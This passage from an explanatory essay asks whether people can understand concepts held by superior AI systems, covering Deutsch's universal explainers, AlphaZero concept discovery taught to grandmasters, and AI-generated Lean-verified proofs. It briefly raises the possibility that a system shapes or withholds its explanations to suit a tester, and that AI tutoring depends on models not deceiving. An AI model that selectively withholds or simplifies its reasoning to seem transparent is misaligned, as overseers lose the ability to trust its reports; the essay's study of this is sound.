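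Edward uses chess to show why this difference matters. A child who knows the rules watches a game and sees a player resign. The winner explains that he could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrates it on the board. The child still can't follow, and he can follow such explanations only when the position is fairly simple. Yet he has every concept the explanation uses: king, move and checkmate.

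Davidson and Nagel could therefore both be right. Perhaps we could translate everything a superior being says into English, as Davidson held, and still be unable to understand some of the translations. Yampolskiy's conclusion also becomes more plausible, since it doesn't require alien concepts. A system could share every concept a tester can think to ask about and still give explanations she can't follow.

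### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. To say they lack something no amount of speed or memory could supply is to claim that part of the world has no explanation people could reach, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

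Deutsch discusses the comparison with ants in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. He says that part of the difference is hardware, which people could add, and that a human brain can in principle run any program a computer can. If some kind of thinking required a special part of the brain, an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it.

Deutsch draws a milder conclusion in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He told the interviewer that AI could explain itself in a way that humans understand. But he thought this would be a move away from artificial general intelligence, because a system that thinks as people do has to speculate and criticise.

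Deutsch's first point assumes that understanding grows with speed and memory. A contributor to the forum discussion objected that if a person needs a notebook to work something out, the understanding may belong to the person and notebook together. He said that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but would have had no idea why. Another contributor replied that Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, so being able to run any program is only part of his case. That reading is fair, but it means Deutsch needs a separate reason to think people can explain everything.

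In his second point, Deutsch moves too quickly from "people can't understand it" to "it has no explanation". Rees claimed that some other mind might have the explanation. Deutsch can say that we have no reason to believe in such explanations, but that doesn't show they are impossible.

Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage. He attributed the differences between people to culture, interests and what they already know, and gave the example of a friend who will never learn Mandarin because he doesn't want to do the work. Patel found it simpler to suppose that people differ in ability.

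Even if Deutsch is right about what a tester could understand after a change of culture and twenty years of study, his answer doesn't help her judge a loan decision in an afternoon.

Deutsch and Conitzer also disagree less than they seem to. Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, while Deutsch's remedy includes adding hardware to them. Nagel likewise limits his claim to people whose mental faculties aren't dramatically better than our own. If someone needed a much improved brain to understand a machine's concept, that would be consistent with both Nagel's view and Deutsch's.

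### What would settle the question

To show that his dilemma applies to real systems, Yampolskiy would need to find actual decisions for which every explanation short enough to follow is inadequate for some specific purpose, even when listeners can ask about its parts. Researchers could start looking for such cases now by having people use explanations to predict a system's decisions.

Evidence that a concept is beyond human reach would be much harder to obtain. Conitzer would need a concept that able people failed to learn even with good teaching, plenty of time and computers to help them, and poor teaching could always explain the failure. Deutsch would need to show that people with their present brains can understand whatever a machine understands, and not just use its results. Each machine-only concept that people learn supports his view, but it can't establish that they could learn them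 all. Chess grandmasters, and mathematicians reading machine-written proofs, have begun to supply examples of both success and failure in learning such concepts.

Conversational tests favour systems that simplify. Suppose the lawyer asks why her system rejected a claim under a will, and it replies in two clear sentences. It may have decided exactly as she would have, or it may have weighed thousands of details of previous disputes and picked the two it expected her to follow. If it had reported everything, she would probably have concluded that it was confused. A smooth exchange may therefore show only that the system has adapted its answers to her.

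She can learn more by asking the system to write separate explanations of how it decides such claims for a child, a lawyer and a specialist with a week to read. Different colleagues then use each explanation to predict the system's verdicts on the same 200 new claims. Suppose they correctly predict 70% of the verdicts with the child's version, 85% with the lawyer's and 97% with the specialist's. Then the simpler versions left out things that matter, but people can understand nearly everything the verdicts depend on.

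If the predictions instead stop improving at 85%, she should examine the verdicts that her colleagues predicted wrongly. Some may be the system's mistakes. But if courts keep agreeing with the system on those claims, it is using something that its explanations haven't conveyed. She can't tell from the explanations alone whether it couldn't convey this or chose not to.

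## Whether people can learn concepts that only the machine has

If the lawyer's system relies on something that its explanations haven't conveyed, she will want to know whether anyone could teach it to her. Researchers have studied this question in fields where machines outperform everyone. Chess suits this research because programs have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, and centuries of play give a good record of what people already know.

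### Searching AlphaZero for new chess ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet it arrived at much of what people know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the program's internal numbers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. The paper interprets this as a drift towards alien representations. Another possibility is that by then the network has turned this information into a choice of move and no longer needs to keep it.

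In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activations.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible moves and replies. It prefers one line of play and rates others as worse. The researchers assumed that it has a reason for this preference, and that the reason leaves a trace in its internal numbers all along the line. Let **z**⁺ₜ be those numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**⁻ₜ the numbers after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector **v** such that

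**v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met the conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero and leaves out irrelevant detail. (A vector of zeros also meets the conditions as written, so a working version has to demand some positive difference.)

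They applied this method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, which means it would score about 61% against the other. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in training.

#### Two filters

Many of the vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers checked whether each could be taught to another program:

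1. They found positions in which the vector's conditions held, which they called prototypes.
2. As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

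The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero, and extracted the main patterns in its internal numbers for each set. They then tried to rebuild each vector from each set of patterns separately, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer fit, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, so only 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both.

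The novelty filter compares games, so it can't detect ideas that grandmasters know but rarely play. A player may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. A vector that passes the filter is therefore likely, but not certain, to be new to people. The difference between the two sets of games was also fairly small. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more independent directions than the human games (8,269 against 7,857).

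### Four grandmasters take the lesson

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. In the third they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

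| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's final score is slightly uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives it as 44% (7 of 16), and the 6-point increase in the journal version fits that figure.

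If we treat every answer as independent, the overall rise of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is still more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

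#### What one of the concepts looked like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakens the black king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, White loses 9 points of material and gains 6, but still stands better after the exchange. If Black had not pushed the pawn, the same exchange would leave White in a lost position.

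A second puzzle for the same concept requires playing a quiet queen move and then offering the pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept missed both ideas and called part of AlphaZero's plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the puzzles at first, but later solved two of the four new ones.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, which would fit many chess plans. They suspect that AlphaZero mostly combines ideas people already know, but applies them in positions where people have learned not to. If so, AlphaZero and a grandmaster may both have the concept of a queen sacrifice but differ over its extension, much as Anna and Ben differ over second cousins.

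#### What else could explain the gains

Unlike the student programs, the grandmasters had no comparison group trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this experiment tend to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. The researchers reply that world champions already look for unobvious ideas. That makes the explanation less likely, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the gain came from looking for strange moves.

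The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so the later ones weren't easier by design. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, they could well have been easier or harder by chance. This also makes the two failed lessons hard to interpret. The concept may have been hard for people to learn, the new puzzles may have been harder, or the player may have overthought them, which the researchers list as a possible cause.

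A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so an equally good move would have counted as wrong. A player could also get full marks by correctly guessing which move AlphaZero would choose, without understanding why it was strong. This is the human simulator in reverse, with a person predicting the machine's verdict.

### Move 37 and the games people play afterwards

Schut and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. Anyone who has seen the game can repeat the move in the same position, but a player who has learned the idea behind it would also find similar moves in other positions and know when not to play them.

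Chess players have studied AlphaZero's games for years and picked out patterns by hand. If people's games come to look more like a program's, some of the change may come from memorization, because the same opening positions come up often enough for players to memorize the program's replies. Positions forty moves into a game almost never recur, so improvement there is better evidence that players have learned something general. Memorization may also explain some of the change in how people have played Go since 2016.

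### A machine that teaches by talking

The grandmasters could only look at AlphaZero's continuations. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would show them why their plans fail. Kim and colleagues go further and propose that a language model do the teaching. It would offer explanations without being asked and change its approach when something didn't work.

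In their example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model talks with a chess player. It finds that she understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It introduces a concept under a new name, "super_chess_37", and sets her puzzles slightly harder than she could solve alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn most from tasks like these, which they can manage with guidance. She can ask questions at any point, and her questions help the model choose the next puzzle.

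This example is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues expect such lessons to be hard to evaluate. The pupil's replies shape each lesson, so researchers will have trouble repeating one or isolating what made it work. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for pupils to some extent, but this seems risky when the purpose is to find out what people can learn. Two copies of GPT-5 reached nearly perfect accuracy with tangrams using descriptions that people could hardly follow, and a model pupil might likewise understand a lesson that no person would.

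They also want researchers to measure results outside the conversation, such as whether people can debug a model faster. In chess, the pupil's later games provide such a measure. In a field where nobody can yet judge the answers, a pupil might learn something false and be confident in it.

The approach depends on the model cooperating. In 2025, Kim and colleagues thought that most advanced models were not yet showing severe, overt deception, and saw this as a reason to develop the method soon. But even a cooperative model may be a poor tutor. The chatbots that Shaikh and colleagues tested almost never asked a question when they needed to, and a tutor who doesn't ask can't find out what the pupil has misunderstood. Those models are old, but the same check would be a sensible first test for a newer one.

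### Proofs that a computer has checked and nobody has understood

A chess pupil who starts to win has learned something useful, but mathematicians usually want more from a proof than its result. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where they break down. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

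Many of the proofs have a second version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The computer can do this without any understanding of the subject, because it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. For example, a proof that two even numbers *m* and *n* always have an even sum might run:

1. *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*, by the definition of "even".
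2. *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b*, by substitution.
3. 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), by the distributive law.
4. *m* + *n* is even, by the definition again.

A person reading these lines can also see why the claim is true. If both numbers split into pairs, so does their total. The computer would check a million lines in the same way, but a person who read them all might never see the reason.

#### Where the guarantee ends

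A successful check shows that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If the file defined "even" as "a multiple of 4", every step above would still work with 4 in place of 2, and the computer would accept the proof, but the theorem would be about a different concept. So someone has to read the definitions and the final statement and confirm that the words have their usual mathematical meanings. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, an article in The Indian Express, describes a shared library of Lean definitions, which reduces the work further because people can reuse definitions that others have already examined.

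The readable paper may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch with Navier–Stokes. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution but differs from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to understand the verified proof would then learn the wrong proof, just as the lawyer would learn the wrong concept if her system's account of "second cousin" didn't match its verdicts.

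#### Two things people want from a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to come together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof without producing an intelligible one.

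Mathematicians have also had the opposite problem, where people could follow the ideas in a proof but couldn't be certain of the result. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and a large amount of computation. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales turned to a computer to check it.

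De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes question, and that a solution would also need an intelligible proof. Their conclusion depends partly on how they choose to use the word "solution". But their distinction shows what a tester lacks when they know that a machine is right but can't say why.

#### Unreadable papers and unreachable ideas

Many experts have struggled to read the October papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and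 revised fourteen others. It adds that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

None of this shows that the ideas are beyond human understanding, since bad writing would have the same effect. People edited the paper on one result, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans better explanations and citations in future releases. If specialists can restate an argument in familiar terms after a few months of work, its ideas were new but people could learn them. A computer-checked proof that many able specialists still couldn't restate after years of trying would come closer to what Conitzer needs.

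In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 families could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding to the machines as well. He was also answering the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work and accused OpenAI of disregarding research norms. Aaronson compares the objection that nobody asked for the work to asking Ramanujan who had wanted his identities.

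They disagree about whether OpenAI should have released the papers, but neither thinks correct results alone are enough. In a lecture on 9 October, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics.

People can't learn from a proof they aren't allowed to read. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be sure it is correct before they release it. At a meeting in London three days later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

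### Telling learning from copying

A tester can separate learning from copying by testing people on cases the lesson didn't cover. For chess, this takes three kinds of position. The first calls for the concept the player studied, and the second calls for an AlphaZero concept the player hasn't studied. The third is a near miss, where a familiar-looking AlphaZero move would be a mistake, such as the position where the queen sacrifice fails because Black hasn't pushed the pawn.

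| What the player took from the lesson | New positions, same concept | Positions for another concept | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moves shown in the lesson | No better | No better | No better |
| A habit of looking for strange moves | Better | Better | Worse |
| The concept | Better | Little or no better | Better |

She should also have a second group of players study random positions from AlphaZero's games for the same length of time. If the first group would solve 47% of the new puzzles and the second 25%, matching the grandmasters' scores after and before their lesson, she would need about 75 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 puzzles a player, that means six or seven players per group, and more if some players are much stronger than others. It would be hard to find enough world champions for both groups, but strong grandmasters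 might do.

For a proof, she can remove one of the theorem's assumptions and ask a mathematician who has studied the proof whether the result still holds and, if it doesn't, which step fails. A mathematician who understood the proof should usually be able to say where it used the assumption, while one who knows only that it passed a computer check can do little more than run the check again. She can also ask the mathematician to prove a related result without the AI, or to explain the idea to a colleague who then tries to prove one. Failing one of these tasks is weak evidence that the mathematician didn't understand the proof, since people who understand a proof often can't extend it.

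People can use a result well without learning the concept behind it. A mathematician can safely build on a checked theorem as long as its statement means what she thinks it means. An engineer may need only the result. But someone without the concept can't tell when a slightly different case needs a different answer, so they have to go back to the machine each time.

The lawyer could run a small version of the chess experiment on the claims whose verdicts her colleagues failed to predict. She would give one group of colleagues half of those claims to study, along with the system's verdicts, and give a second group the same number of claims chosen at random. Both groups would then predict the verdicts on the remaining half, mixed with similar claims that the system decided the other way. If only the first group improves, people have learned at least part of what the system was using, even if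 nobody has a name for it yet.
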